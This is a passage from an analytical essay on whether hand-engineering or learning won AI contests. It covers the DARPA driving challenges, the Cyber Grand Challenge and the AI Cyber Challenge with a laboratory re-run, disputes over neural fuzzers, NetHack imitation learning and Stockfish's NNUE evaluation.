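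Stanley's vision software continued to learn during the race. The vehicle's lasers could detect obstacles about 22 metres ahead, which was far enough for 25 mph, but the team estimated from the 2004 course that Stanley would need to reach 35 mph. The camera could often see 70 metres ahead. The software learned the colours of a patch of ground that the lasers had already found to be clear, then looked for connected ground of similar colour farther away. It kept updating those colours as the light and surface changed, and in one test it adapted from pavement to grass in under a second.

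The team used the camera only to set Stanley's speed, not to steer, because even perfectly flat ground can change colour. If the camera found no clear corridor within 40 metres, Stanley slowed to 25 mph, a speed at which the lasers alone were enough.

The third learned part consisted of only two numbers in a hand-written rule that slowed the vehicle after a jolt and then let it speed up again gradually. The team fitted these numbers, the largest acceptable shock and the rate of recovery, to recordings of a human driving over rough ground.

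People wrote most of the rest. To choose a path, Stanley compared possible shifts to the left or right, some gradual and some sharp. It penalised those that hit obstacles, left the corridor or strayed from the middle of the road. A separate formula turned the chosen path into a steering angle $\beta$:

$$\beta(t) = \psi(t) + \arctan\frac{k\,x(t)}{u(t)}.$$

Here $\psi$ is the direction of the path relative to the vehicle, $x$ is the sideways distance between the front wheels and the path, $u$ is the speed, and $k$ sets how strongly the vehicle corrects. When the wheels are on the path, they point along it. As $x$ grows, they turn more sharply back toward the path, but the same distance produces a gentler correction at high speed. The formula requires no training data, though the team also added corrections for delays and tyre slip, which they calibrated in testing.

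Without its camera, Stanley would have had to stay at or below 25 mph for the whole race. Thrun and colleagues roughly estimate from the race logs that it would have finished in about 7 hours 5 minutes, 11 minutes slower than it did, which might have put it behind Sandstorm. The camera may therefore have decided who won, but by this estimate Stanley would still have finished within ten hours without it. The finishing time was calculated rather than measured in a second run, and it doesn't show how Stanley would have done without the fitted laser settings.

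Carnegie Mellon had again prepared detailed routes, and its two vehicles, Sandstorm and H1ghlander, finished within minutes of Stanley. Stanley drove an average of 74 cm off the corridor's centre line, nearly always because of obstacles. In Beer Bottle Pass, the hardest part of the course, it averaged 66 cm to the right of the line, and Stanley's team suspects that driving on the line there would have been fatal in many places. This is strong evidence that Stanley needed to react to its sensors and not just follow a route file, but weaker evidence for learning, because a hand-written search chose where Stanley went.

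### Boss and the Urban Challenge, 2007

The Urban Challenge added moving traffic, junctions, parking and blocked roads. Eleven vehicles shared the course with about 50 human-driven cars. Boss finished roughly 19 minutes ahead of Stanford's new entry, Junior, and 26 minutes ahead of Virginia Tech's Odin.

Boss is the best example for the view that engineering decided these races. *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2008) describes how people drew the vehicle's road map by hand from aerial images. Lasers detected the painted lane markings, which the software used to correct the vehicle's position on that map. The correction exceeded half a metre for more than 16 minutes of the race and peaked at 2.5 metres. Without it, Boss would probably have spent significant time off the road or in the wrong lane.

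The rules for recognising traffic were just as explicit. Boss treated an object as a vehicle only if it had moved recently and was in a lane or a parking lot. The team admits this was primitive, because Boss would wait as long behind a barrel as behind a stopped car. Their account of Boss's perception includes nothing like Stanley's self-training camera.

To drive along a lane, Boss generated a set of short paths ending at different distances from the lane's centre. For each end point it tried a smooth path and a sharper one, then picked the best path by hand-written criteria such as smoothness and distance from obstacles. In parking lots, which have no lanes, it searched backwards from the goal over position, direction and speed. The search produced a usable plan quickly and improved it for as long as time allowed. When a new obstacle appeared, the planner repaired the existing plan instead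 of starting again.

The team put a lot of work into how Boss should recover from failures. If Boss couldn't get along a lane, it tried goals 20, 30 and 40 metres ahead, then backed up 10 metres to look again from a different angle. At a blocked junction it tried other exits, then places farther and farther beyond the junction. If it had moved less than a metre in five minutes, a separate routine sent it to a nearby spot chosen partly at random, in the hope that it would no longer detect whatever had stopped it.

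Boss needed these routines. At one point, it waited behind a vehicle at a stop line and did not detect that the vehicle had left, because a bug had stopped the planner from updating its list of moving obstacles. Eventually the recovery software had Boss make a U-turn and take another road. The detour added 2.7 km, but Boss kept going.

### Testing the claim that engineering beat learning

The claim that hand-engineering beat learning fails for the 2005 race. Stanley, the winner, used learning to interpret its laser data, see farther and choose its speed, and its builders thought this helped. It beat two vehicles from the team best known for preparing its route in advance. Stanley was still mostly hand-engineered, but that doesn't make its win a defeat for learning.

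The 2005 race also does not show that learning beat engineering, because the winning margin was minutes in a race of nearly seven hours and the leading vehicles differed in far more than their use of learning. Stanley's engineers also limited what the learned parts could do. The camera could slow the vehicle but not steer it, and the fitted parameters were used within rules that people understood.

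A vehicle with largely hand-written software won the 2007 race, but this was not a victory over learning, because no rival was similar apart from relying on learning. The DARPA races compared whole vehicles, each with its own sensors, computers, budget and team. In the nuPlan simulator, hand-written and learned planners at least drove the same car with the same information.

Another DARPA programme from the same period, Learning Applied to Ground Robots (LAGR), came closer to a controlled test. Every team received the same model of robot and a baseline driving program from the government. The teams submitted their own software, and government testers ran it on courses the teams hadn't seen. The baseline provided a fixed standard for comparison, and the identical robots removed the hardware differences that make the races so hard to interpret.

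But LAGR also compared complete programs. A team could rewrite the baseline's map or path planner while adding a learned part, so any lead over the baseline was the combined effect of all the team's changes.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge, 2016

DARPA later applied the same kind of prize contest to software security. In the final of the Cyber Grand Challenge, held in Las Vegas in August 2016, seven cyber reasoning systems competed without human help for a $2 million first prize. Each system defended its own copies of the same deliberately flawed programs, which ran on a simplified operating system. It had to find the flaws, patch its own copies and prove that it could attack its rivals' copies.

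For each program in each round, a system's score was, up to a constant, the product of three numbers:

$$\text{score} = A \times S \times E.$$

Availability, $A$, ran from 0 to 1 and fell if the program stopped working properly or became too slow. Security, $S$, was 2 if no rival broke into the program during the round and 1 if any did. Evaluation, $E$, rose from 1 to 2 with the share of rivals that the system broke into.

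This made patching a gamble. Installing a patch took the program offline for a round, so $A$ and the score dropped to zero. Suppose a rival will break into an unpatched program in each of the next $n$ rounds. Leaving it unpatched earns $nE$. Installing a perfect patch earns nothing in the first round and $2E in each of the others, a total of $2(n-1)E$, so patching is better only if $n$ is greater than 2. If no rival had found the flaw, patching only lost a round's points, and a patch that slowed the program down kept lowering the score afterwards.

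The winner was Mayhem, built by ForAllSecure, a company founded by Carnegie Mellon researchers. It combined fuzzing with symbolic execution, a way of solving for inputs that reach a given branch of a program. Each method makes up for a weakness in the other. Suppose a program reaches its flawed code only if four bytes of the input equal a particular value. A fuzzer that picks those bytes at random has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of matching the value on each try. Symbolic execution treats the bytes as unknowns, records the condition at the branch and uses an equation solver to find values that satisfy it. This takes almost no time for a simple comparison.

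Symbolic execution struggles on larger programs because each branch can double the number of paths to follow, so thirty branches in a row can produce more than a billion paths. A fuzzer runs the program without analyzing these paths, so it can complete many runs in the same time. Mayhem ran both methods side by side and passed useful inputs between them, which let the fuzzer start from places it would never have reached by guessing.

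Mayhem then tried to turn the crashes it found into working attacks, and it generated and tested patches. Its builders had also written the strategy for deciding whether and when to install a patch, which weighed the protection a patch offered against the points that installing it would lose. Under the scoring formula, a poor strategy could have wasted the work of a very good bug-finder, even though the strategy played no part in finding flaws.

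Mayhem won with 270,042 points, about 3% more than Xandra, which came second with 262,036. Mechanical Phish came third with 254,452. Mayhem malfunctioned partway through the final and did little for much of the rest. It could still win because a program kept earning points as long as it ran and no rival broke into it, even if its defender did nothing. The final score therefore reflects Mayhem's early lead and the scoring rules as well as its skill at finding bugs.

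All of the finalists relied mainly on hand-written program analysis, so the Cyber Grand Challenge couldn't show whether that approach was better than learning. Days later, Mayhem entered the capture-the-flag contest at the hacking conference DEF CON, where the contest used a similar format that year. It finished last, behind 14 human teams, who could use automatic tools of their own. DARPA later held a similar contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, whose entrants could use language models.

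### Sufficient designs and necessary parts

A winner's account can establish that a design was good enough, because that takes only one working example. Stanley showed that a vehicle could cross 132 miles of desert using sensors anyone could buy and without a single network trained to do all the driving. Mayhem showed that its design was enough to find, attack and patch flaws in small programs without human help.

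A builder's account can't establish which parts of a system were needed. Boss's team, for example, gave more than one explanation for its win. Urmson and colleagues call Boss's ability to recover from errors a key element of the victory, and *Autonomous Driving in Traffic* (2009), a later article on Boss, likewise stresses safe handling of abnormal situations and glitches. But the team also told Electronic Design, a trade magazine, that it owed its success to the software that displayed what Boss sensed and how it responded, which let engineers find and fix bad behaviour. All of this may be true, but we can't tell how much each contributed because there was no version of Boss without the recovery routines, or team without the display, to compare against.

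The accounts do agree on the value of testing. Stanford's team measured the average distance between failures serious enough for a human driver to have to step in, which rose from about one mile in December 2004 to 20 miles by July 2005. If failures came at random at the July rate, the chance of finishing a 132-mile race without one would be $e^{-132/20}$, or about 1 in 700. The car drove its last 418 miles before the qualifying event without such a failure, including one run of 200 miles.

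Stanley's team left the vehicle's radar out of the race for the sake of reliability. The radar was very good at spotting large obstacles in tests, but during qualifying its software driver sometimes made the receiving computer stall.

Boss drove more than 3,000 km autonomously during development, and the team regularly tested it against a playbook of more than 250 driving situations. They also ran endurance tests as long as the race. One of these exposed an electrical fault that cut all power to the vehicle, which the team traced to a 2 mm gash in a wire. The fault could easily have ended Boss's race, and neither a better planner nor a better-trained network would have prevented it.

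More testing didn't always produce a better result, however. Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues (2006) report in *A Robust Approach to High-Speed Navigation for Unrehearsed Desert Terrain* that Carnegie Mellon's vehicles covered over 3,500 km of desert trails before the 2005 race. Stanley had driven itself about 1,900 km when development stopped, but it beat both Carnegie Mellon vehicles. Testing probably had more effect on which vehicles finished than on which finisher won.

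## Laboratory re-runs of contest tasks

After a contest ends, researchers can try simpler tools on its tasks or change one part of a system at a time. In *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) ran an ordinary fuzzer and two basic patching agents on the vulnerabilities from the 2025 final of that contest, the successor to the Cyber Grand Challenge. The fuzzer found about half of the vulnerabilities and each agent patched about half, though under easier conditions than the contest's.

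### The AI Cyber Challenge final, 2025

Seven of 42 teams reached the final. Their cyber reasoning systems ran for about 143 hours without human help, and each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The systems searched 53 projects built from real open-source software in C and Java, such as curl, which transfers files over the internet, and Wireshark, which analyses network traffic. The organisers had planted flaws in most of these projects. They wrote most of the flaws by hand so that a language model couldn't recall them from its training data.

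They also supplied fuzzing harnesses for 48 of the projects and left the other five unscored. A system proved a vulnerability by submitting an input that triggered it through one of these harnesses. A proof was worth up to 2 points and a patch up to 6. Correctly pairing a proof with its patch earned up to 4 more, but a wrong pairing lost points. Systems could also earn a little by judging whether a security alert was genuine. The points for a proof or patch fell steadily, reaching half at the deadline, which was 12 hours for a whole code base and 6 hours for a recent change to one.

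To discourage guessing, the organisers multiplied the score for each challenge by

$$1-(1-r)^4,$$

where $r$ is the share of a system's submissions that were accurate. This is a lenient rule, since a system that is wrong half the time loses only about 6%.

| System | Proofs | Patches | Judging alerts | Pairing | Total | Spent on language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 79.6 | 171.0 | 6.0 | 136.2 | 392.8 | $29,400 |
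| Buttercup | 52.4 | 100.9 | 1.0 | 65.1 | 219.4 | $21,100 |
| RoboDuck | 54.3 | 101.6 | 4.9 | 49.8 | 210.7 | $11,500 |
| FuzzingBrain | 52.3 | 68.8 | 6.2 | 26.4 | 153.7 | $12,200 |
| Artiphishell | 47.8 | 54.3 | 8.5 | 25.3 | 135.9 | $2,900 |
| BugBuster | 70.1 | 14.2 | 9.7 | 11.0 | 105.0 | $1,100 |
| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 9.6 | $600 |

Atlantis scored nearly 80% more than the runner-up, Buttercup. RoboDuck finished 8.7 points behind Buttercup and would have placed second if it had not lost 16.3 points for inaccuracy, as fewer than half of its submissions were correct.

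Together, the seven systems found 54 of the planted vulnerabilities and patched 43. Published percentages for these results differ because DARPA changed its count of planted flaws. In *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, Carney, the contest's programme manager, put the total at 70, so the systems had found 77% and patched 61%. A DARPA podcast also uses 70. After a further review, DARPA corrected the total to 63 in *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), which raised the percentages to 86% and 68%. Zhang, Park and colleagues also count 63, and they leave out the five projects that had no fuzzing harnesses. The seven flaws dropped from the count may have been in those projects, but DARPA gave no reason for the correction beyond the review.

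### Atlantis, BugBuster and FuzzingBrain

The finalists relied on language models to very different degrees. Team Atlanta, from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, designed Atlantis to include any technique that contributed something the others didn't. Several bug-finding modules ran independently and passed promising inputs to one another. Some used fuzzing and symbolic execution, while others had language models write test inputs, programs that generate inputs, or complete proofs. Atlantis had eight different patching agents and stopped as soon as one produced a valid patch. The team spent more than any other on both computing and language models.

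BugBuster, from a team based at Northwestern University, relied on fuzzers and conventional program analysis to find bugs, and used language models only for supporting tasks such as writing starting inputs for the fuzzers. The team simplified several methods from academic papers, replacing sophisticated optimisations with something more practical. BugBuster had the second-highest score for proving vulnerabilities and spent about a twenty-seventh as much on language models as Atlantis did. It finished sixth because a bug in its patch submission system left it with hardly any points for patches.

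FuzzingBrain, from a team based at Texas A&M University, took the opposite approach and ran 23 separate strategies, each a short Python program that directed a language model in its own way. Models also wrote more than 90% of its code. Trail of Bits, which made Buttercup, published a comparison of the finalists before the results were out. That comparison, *AIxCC finals*, estimates from interviews that about 90% of FuzzingBrain's proofs came from direct reasoning by language models. FuzzingBrain fell back on fuzzing when that failed.

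BugBuster earned more points than FuzzingBrain for proofs in C (49.1 to 22.6) but fewer in Java (21.1 to 29.7). The scores alone don't show why the order reversed, but the reversal is consistent with the results Zhang, Park and colleagues got from a fuzzer with no language model.

### What an ordinary fuzzer could find

The baseline was a parallel fuzzer, which runs many copies of itself at once and shares useful inputs among them. It found 30 of the 40 vulnerabilities planted in C (75%) but only 4 of the 23 in Java (17%), for a total of 34 out of 63.

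Java was harder for several reasons. Many of the Java programs expect structured input such as XML, a text format with strict rules, and reject anything malformed. Many of the planted flaws made a program hang or run out of memory, which fuzzers handle poorly. The standard starting inputs for the Java projects were also worse than those for C.

Zhang, Park and colleagues gave the fuzzer ideal conditions because they wanted to measure how hard each vulnerability was to find, not to build a rival system. They ran it only on harnesses that led to a planted vulnerability and gave each harness 16 processor cores for up to six hours. They did this three times and counted a vulnerability as found if any run succeeded.

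Knowing which harness to use is a large advantage. Wireshark came with 47, and a contest system couldn't know which ones mattered. Running one harness on 16 cores for six hours takes 96 core-hours, so running all 47 this way would take about 4,500. Counting the best of three runs also helps. A fuzzer with a 50% chance of finding a flaw in one run has an 87.5% chance of finding it at least once in three, but a contest system got only one attempt. The figure of 34 is therefore probably higher than the same fuzzer would have achieved in the final.

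### What the language models added

The contest systems found 22 vulnerabilities that the fuzzer missed, 8 in C and 14 in Java. DARPA's total for the systems was 54, so they also found 32 of the fuzzer's 34. Neither the systems nor the fuzzer found the remaining seven vulnerabilities. The contest totals combine seven systems, so any single system's advantage over the fuzzer may have been much smaller.

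Zhang, Park and colleagues credit the 22 extra finds mainly to language models. Nearly every finalist ran a parallel fuzzer much like the baseline, so the difference must come from what they added to it. Only a few teams added advanced conventional methods such as symbolic execution, yet most systems found things the baseline could not, and nearly all of them used language models. FuzzingBrain, the clearest case, added only language models to parallel fuzzing and found several of the 22.

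The vulnerabilities also suggest this. Some were in code that a program reaches only after decompressing its input. A fuzzer that flips bits in a compressed file nearly always corrupts it, so the program rejects the file before reaching the flaw. A language model can read the source code, notice the decompression step and write a short script that builds the malicious data and then compresses it. Triggering other flaws required a valid spreadsheet or text that matched a particular pattern. Fifteen of the 22 vulnerabilities were in challenges about a recent code change, where the system could see which lines were new and concentrate on those.

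This evidence is good but indirect, because nobody re-ran a finalist with its language models switched off, and the contest logs were too incomplete to trace most individual finds to a technique. Five teams gave their fuzzers inputs collected before the contest, while the baseline used the standard configuration. Better starting inputs could explain some of the 14 Java finds, but not FuzzingBrain's, because its team brought no such collection.

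The Java scores are useful here because the organisers released all but one of the Java vulnerabilities in the first two of the contest's seven phases, when most systems were still working. RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain, the two systems that gave language models the largest role, had the highest Java scores for proofs, 31.6 and 29.7. Atlantis came third with 27.0. It might well have led if it had not failed on every challenge from Apache POI, a library for reading office documents, which contained 7 of the 23 Java vulnerabilities.

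### Patching with Claude Code

The re-run also tested how much of the patching a general-purpose agent could do. Zhang, Park and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which is not designed specifically for security work, a working proof of each vulnerability and the crash report. They let it attempt up to three patches, repeated the exercise three times and pooled the results. Claude Code correctly patched 33 of the 63 vulnerabilities. MultiRetrieval, a minimal agent written for security patching, correctly patched 31 under similar conditions, and together the two agents patched 36. Model fees for the whole experiment cost about $120 for Claude Code and $222 for MultiRetrieval.

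Claude Code produced patches that passed every automatic test for 53 vulnerabilities, but two reviewers who checked the patches by hand rejected its work on 20 of them. For a program stuck in an infinite loop, for example, an agent would often add a fixed limit on the number of repetitions without fixing the cause of the loop. The manual review lowered Claude Code's success rate from 84% to 52%.

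The finalists patched 16 vulnerabilities that neither agent could, and failed on nine that at least one agent could fix. Comparing their total of 43 with Claude Code's 33 is difficult because some conditions favored the finalists and others favored Claude Code. The finalists had to find most vulnerabilities before patching them, while Claude Code received the proofs. But the finalists may have faced a more forgiving standard than the reviewers applied, since the contest's scoring rules describe only automatic tests. The finalists also had newer models. Both laboratory agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, while the models Carney lists as the finalists' most used include Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3.

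One of the nine failures comes close to a controlled comparison. MultiRetrieval, one of Atlantis's eight patching agents, fixed a Wireshark vulnerability in the laboratory that Atlantis did not fix in the contest. The agent had too little time there. Atlantis allowed 30 minutes per vulnerability because it had dozens of challenges to handle at once, and building Wireshark used up most of that time.

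### Why Atlantis won by so much

Atlantis had the highest scores for proofs and patches, but it gained most of its lead after its closest competitors had stopped working, so the scoreboard does not by itself show that its techniques were much better. Buttercup showed no activity after the third phase, and RoboDuck showed none after the fourth. Lacrosse produced more than 1,200 proofs of the same vulnerability before it ran out of resources and crashed.

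Many of the later vulnerabilities were easy to find. Wireshark alone had 12 of the 63, and the organisers made most of its flaws discoverable by a fuzzer to test how well systems patched flaws and sorted duplicates. Systems that were still running could collect those points without very sophisticated methods. This is why Zhang, Park and colleagues call stability decisive, along with accuracy, which settled second place. Team Atlanta explains its own win similarly, writing that the contest demanded "extreme engineering reliability" alongside new methods.

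Ordinary software faults also explain most of the vulnerabilities that finalists missed but the plain fuzzer found. Wireshark's 47 harnesses took up about 455 MB each, enough to fill some systems' disks. One flaw in systemd, a component of many Linux systems, crashed the program only on its second run, so a finalist that tested each input once threw away a valid proof. An integer overflow in a video decoder showed up only with a particular error-checking tool, and Buttercup was the only finalist to use that tool successfully there.

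Zhang, Park and colleagues go further and claim that a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have ranked in the top three. The scoring rules make this plausible. A system earned 12 points for proving, patching and pairing a vulnerability immediately, or 9 for doing so halfway to the deadline. Third place took 210.7 points, which a system could have reached by handling 18 vulnerabilities immediately or 24 halfway to the deadline. The fuzzer found 34 vulnerabilities and Claude Code patched 33, although these were not all the same ones.

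The counts of 34 and 33 are measurements, but the top-three claim is an informed guess, because nobody built this system. The laboratory tools didn't have to divide computing power among dozens of harnesses, recognise duplicates or keep running for six days, and several finalists failed at those tasks. Saying that basic techniques would have done well if applied reliably takes the hardest part, reliability, for granted. Zhang, Park and colleagues suggest that organisers enter their own baseline systems in future contests, which would test the claim directly.

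Zhang, Park and colleagues, who published the study at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026, include people from institutions behind Atlantis, FuzzingBrain and Lacrosse, and from Kudu Dynamics, which helped organise the contest. This gave them unusually good access to code and logs, but it also gave some of them an interest in how the results look. However, the finding that standard tools could handle half the tasks hardly makes the contestants or the organisers look good.

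### Neural fuzzers and their disputed gains

Researchers had tried to improve fuzzing with machine learning well before language models could read code. A fuzzer usually gets little guidance from a failed attempt. If a program checks for one exact value, for example, a close guess fails in the same way as a distant one. *NEUZZ* (2018) introduced a fuzzer, also called Neuzz, that trains a neural network to predict which branches of a program an input will reach. The program's behaviour changes abruptly between inputs, but the network's predictions change smoothly, so they can indicate which way to change the input.

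Write $f_i(x)$ for the network's prediction that input $x$ reaches branch $i$. The fuzzer calculates

$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_j}$$

for each byte $x_j$ of the input. A large value, positive or negative, means that changing that byte should have a strong effect on whether the program takes the branch, so the fuzzer concentrates on those bytes. This only works if the network has learned the program's behaviour well enough.

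In the original results, Neuzz beat ten other fuzzers on ten real programs, both in bugs found and in code reached, and it found 31 previously unknown bugs. It also did well on the flawed programs from the Cyber Grand Challenge.

Five years later, Nicolae, Eisele and Zeller (2023), in *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing*, retested Neuzz on 23 programs with 30 runs on each. AFL, a widely used conventional fuzzer, beat Neuzz on 20 of the 23, and Neuzz also found fewer bugs. Their new version, Neuzz++, fixed some of Neuzz's practical problems and did better, but conventional fuzzers still nearly always beat it.

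Neuzz's developers, She, Pei and colleagues, disputed this in *When Revisiting is Wrong!* (2024), arguing that mistakes in the re-test invalidate its main conclusion. They list an initialisation bug, a program crash, and errors in how the re-test collected its training data and results. They also object to the quality of the training data, which matters because Neuzz depends on what its network has learned. In their corrected run, Neuzz beat AFL on four programs.

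If they are right about the bugs, the result on 20 of 23 programs is weak evidence of how good Neuzz is. Their own experiment doesn't restore the original claim, because it covers four programs and compares Neuzz with plain AFL, not with AFL++, the improved successor that four of the AI Cyber Challenge finalists added to their systems. A learned fuzzer is worth using only if it beats the best conventional tool available, and this exchange doesn't establish that Neuzz does.

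Unreliable comparisons are a problem for fuzzing in general. *SoK: Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing* (2024) describes attempts to reproduce parts of eight papers from different areas of the field, and recommends better practices based on the shortcomings found.

Later learned fuzzers have had tougher tests. *LLAMAFUZZ* (2024) adds a language model to a conventional fuzzer to help it handle structured data. The model was trained on example inputs, so it might have done well just by repeating them. To check, the developers gave AFL++, a conventional fuzzer, a selection of the same examples as starting inputs. LLAMAFUZZ still did significantly better on every program in that test except two, where the results were similar. Repeating the examples therefore does not explain the gain. The AI Cyber Challenge re-run did not include this kind of check, and some finalists had starting inputs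 that the baseline fuzzer lacked.

Neuzz's results are therefore a poor guide to what language models can add. Its network had to learn how bytes relate to branches from examples for each program. A language model can already read source code and recognise common file formats, and these abilities seem to have mattered most in the 22 extra finds.

### Networks trained to imitate AutoAscend

In the NetHack Challenge, the hand-engineered AutoAscend beat the learned entries by a wide margin, but the entries differed in too many ways to tell why. To investigate, Piterbarg and colleagues trained networks to copy AutoAscend, changing one part of the network or its training at a time. They suspected that AutoAscend benefited from dividing its play into strategies, from hand-written code for reading the screen, and from an ability to recover from mistakes.

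The researchers modified AutoAscend to record which strategy had chosen each action, then collected about 110,000 of its games, more than 3 billion steps in all. Each network learned to predict AutoAscend's next action from what was on the screen. The researchers started from the design of Chaotic Dwarven GPT-5, which uses an LSTM, a type of network that carries a running summary of the game from one step to the next. They trained every network for 48 hours on one graphics chip, repeated the training six times with different random starting conditions, and scored the results on 1,024 new games.

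They tried three changes. The first split the choice of action in two, so that one part of the network picked a strategy and another part, specific to that strategy, picked the action. The second added a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, while the LSTM still summarized the earlier game. The third combined imitation with reinforcement learning. The table gives the mean game score for each combination.

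| Network | Imitation only | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 658 | 1,204 |
| LSTM, split by strategy | 931 | 1,551 |
| Transformer and LSTM | 1,318 | 1,326 |
| Transformer and LSTM, split by strategy | 1,151 | 1,346 |

All three changes helped the plain LSTM. Splitting by strategy raised its score by about 40%. To check that this gain didn't come from having a larger network, the researchers enlarged the same part of the network without the split, and the score did not improve.

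The benefits were not additive, though, because parts of the learned system interacted. The split lowered the transformer's score when it learned by imitation alone. Reinforcement learning nearly doubled the LSTM's score but barely improved the unsplit transformer's. Someone who had tested the split only on the transformer would have concluded that AutoAscend's division into strategies did not help a learner.

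Piterbarg and colleagues suggest that extra structure helped the plain LSTM because that model was failing to fit the training games. The transformer could fit them too closely, and the same structure made it do worse on new games.

AutoAscend averaged 8,556 in the same study, about five and a half times the best network's 1,551. The medians were 4,918 and 972. The best network closed only about 11% of the gap in mean score between the plain imitator and AutoAscend.

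Piterbarg and colleagues conclude that scaling up imitation won't be enough to match AutoAscend. The mean score levelled off at around 1,000 as the number of training games rose towards 100,000. Enlarging the transformer from about 51 million to 99 million parameters made it perform worse.

That conclusion is convincing for the method Piterbarg and colleagues tested, but it covers only small networks trained for two days on a single chip. They also left out hand-written help like RAPH's, because they wanted lessons that would apply beyond NetHack. Imitation may have been an especially hard way to learn from AutoAscend, which chooses actions using a detailed record of everything it has observed. The networks received only the screen and had to build their own memory. The transformer looked back over just 64 steps, in games that typically lasted more than 27,000. They list longer memory among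 the things to try next.

The best network also rarely left the first level of the dungeon. Its average depth was 1.09 levels, compared with 3.10 for AutoAscend. The transformer trained only by imitation scored lower but went slightly deeper, averaging 1.36. Some of the improvement in score probably came from surviving longer near the start, much as the contest's entrants had raised their scores by camping.

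## Contests repeated over years: how long engineered leads last

A contest held once cannot show how long the winner's advantage will last. The best-known case that leads built on human knowledge are temporary is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. Looking back over 70 years of AI research, Sutton concludes that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". His main reason is that computing keeps getting cheaper. Researchers tend to work as if the amount available were fixed, which makes building in human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a program. But over a period slightly longer than a typical project, far more computing becomes available, and methods that can use it start to perform better.

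Sutton's essay names two general methods, search and learning, so it does not set learned systems against hand-engineered ones. Its chess example is about search. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 through massive, deep search. Sutton recalls that this dismayed the many researchers who had tried to build in human understanding of the game. People had written Deep Blue's search procedure, so a mostly hand-engineered system won. In Sutton's view, the knowledge people write into a system loses its value over time, but a search procedure they write may keep its value.

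The essay is hard to refute because it gives no firm deadline. A few years seems a fair reading of "slightly longer than a typical project", so an engineered lead that lasted well over a decade would count against the essay.

### Chess: Stockfish against Leela

Chess has the most useful record because the same programs have played each other repeatedly. In the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), each season's two best programs play a 100-game final. Stockfish, a free program that volunteers develop, has played in most of these finals since 2018.

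Until August 2020, Stockfish was hand-engineered. It looked ahead with alpha-beta search, which works through possible moves and skips any line that cannot affect the choice. An evaluation function scored the position at the end of each line. Experts had written that function using chess concepts, such as king safety, and tuned it over many test games.

Leela Chess Zero, first released in 2018, followed the design of DeepMind's AlphaZero. Early versions started with only the rules and learned by playing against themselves. Leela also searches with hand-written code, but a large neural network evaluates positions and guides the search towards promising moves.

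| TCEC season | Dates | Stockfish's evaluation | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Nov 2018 – Feb 2019 | Hand-written | Stockfish 50.5, Leela 49.5 |
| 15 | Mar – May 2019 | Hand-written | Leela 53.5, Stockfish 46.5 |
| 16 | Jul – Oct 2019 | Hand-written | Stockfish 54.5, AllieStein 45.5 |
| 17 | Jan – Apr 2020 | Hand-written | Leela 52.5, Stockfish 47.5 |
| 18 | May – Jul 2020 | Hand-written | Stockfish 53.5, Leela 46.5 |
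| 19 | Aug – Oct 2020 | Neural | Stockfish 54.5, Leela 45.5 |

AllieStein, the runner-up in season 16, was also built around a neural network. Leela and Stockfish met in the other four finals before Stockfish changed its evaluation. Each won two, and over the 400 games Leela scored 202 points to Stockfish's 198. Anyone judging by the latest final alone could have concluded in May 2019 that hand-written evaluation was finished and in October that it had recovered.

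Leela beat Stockfish in a 2020 final run by a different organiser, which Chess.com reported under the headline *Leela Chess Zero Beats Stockfish 106-94 In 13th Chess.com Computer Chess Championship*. Only 26 of the 200 games had a winner.

Such close results are hard to interpret because the two programs used different evaluations, searches and hardware. For season 17, TCEC gave programs like Stockfish 88 processor cores and programs like Leela four graphics cards. Nobody knows how many cores are a fair match for one graphics card, and a slightly different allocation could easily have reversed the 202–198 score.

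### Chess: replacing one part

On 6 August 2020, Stockfish's developers added a second evaluation function, a small neural network called NNUE that programmers had first used in shogi, or Japanese chess. Users could choose either the network or the hand-written function, and the same search worked with both.

A network is normally much slower than a formula, and Stockfish evaluates tens of millions of positions a second. NNUE stands for "efficiently updatable neural network" (the letters are in reverse order), and the trick is in its first layer. Each input feature $i$ records that a certain piece stands on a certain square, given where the king is, and has a learned list of numbers $w_i$. The first layer adds up the lists for all the features present in the position, $P$, plus a constant:

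$$h = b + \sum_{i \in P} w_i.$$

An ordinary move takes a piece off one square and puts it on another. That removes one feature, $i$, and adds another, $j$, so the program doesn't need to add everything up again:

$$h' = h - w_i + w_j.$$

The later layers are small enough to compute from scratch each time. The whole network runs on an ordinary processor, so the new Stockfish did not need the graphics cards that Leela used.

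Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports two large tests of the network against the hand-written function. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a program rated $D$ points above its opponent should score an average of

$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}$$

per game, counting a draw as half a point. In the first test, each side had ten seconds plus a tenth of a second per move, on one processor thread. Over 60,000 games the network version won 24,193 and lost 8,543. With draws, that is a score of 63%, or a gain of 93 Elo points. The second test doubled the time and used eight threads. The gain over 40,000 games was 89 points. The margin of error in both tests was about two points.

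This is much better evidence about learning than any of the finals. Both sides had the same search, hardware and clock, so the gain must come from the change of evaluation. Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* reports that the version with the network looked at about half as many positions per second. It still came out far ahead, so the network's better judgement of positions more than made up for a much shallower search.

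The second test is also relevant to Sutton's argument. It gave each side roughly 16 times as much computing per game, yet the network's rating gain fell by only three points. It should have fallen further if deeper search could substitute for a better evaluation. There were more draws, but the network's ratio of wins to losses rose from under three to almost five.

The change gave Stockfish one of the largest single gains in its history, but it barely showed in the championship finals. Stockfish beat Leela 53.5–46.5 in the last final before the change and 54.5–45.5 in the first one after. If the 90-point gain had carried over fully, the second score would have been about 66–34. Leela had improved in the meantime, the time limits were longer, and 73 of the 100 games were draws.

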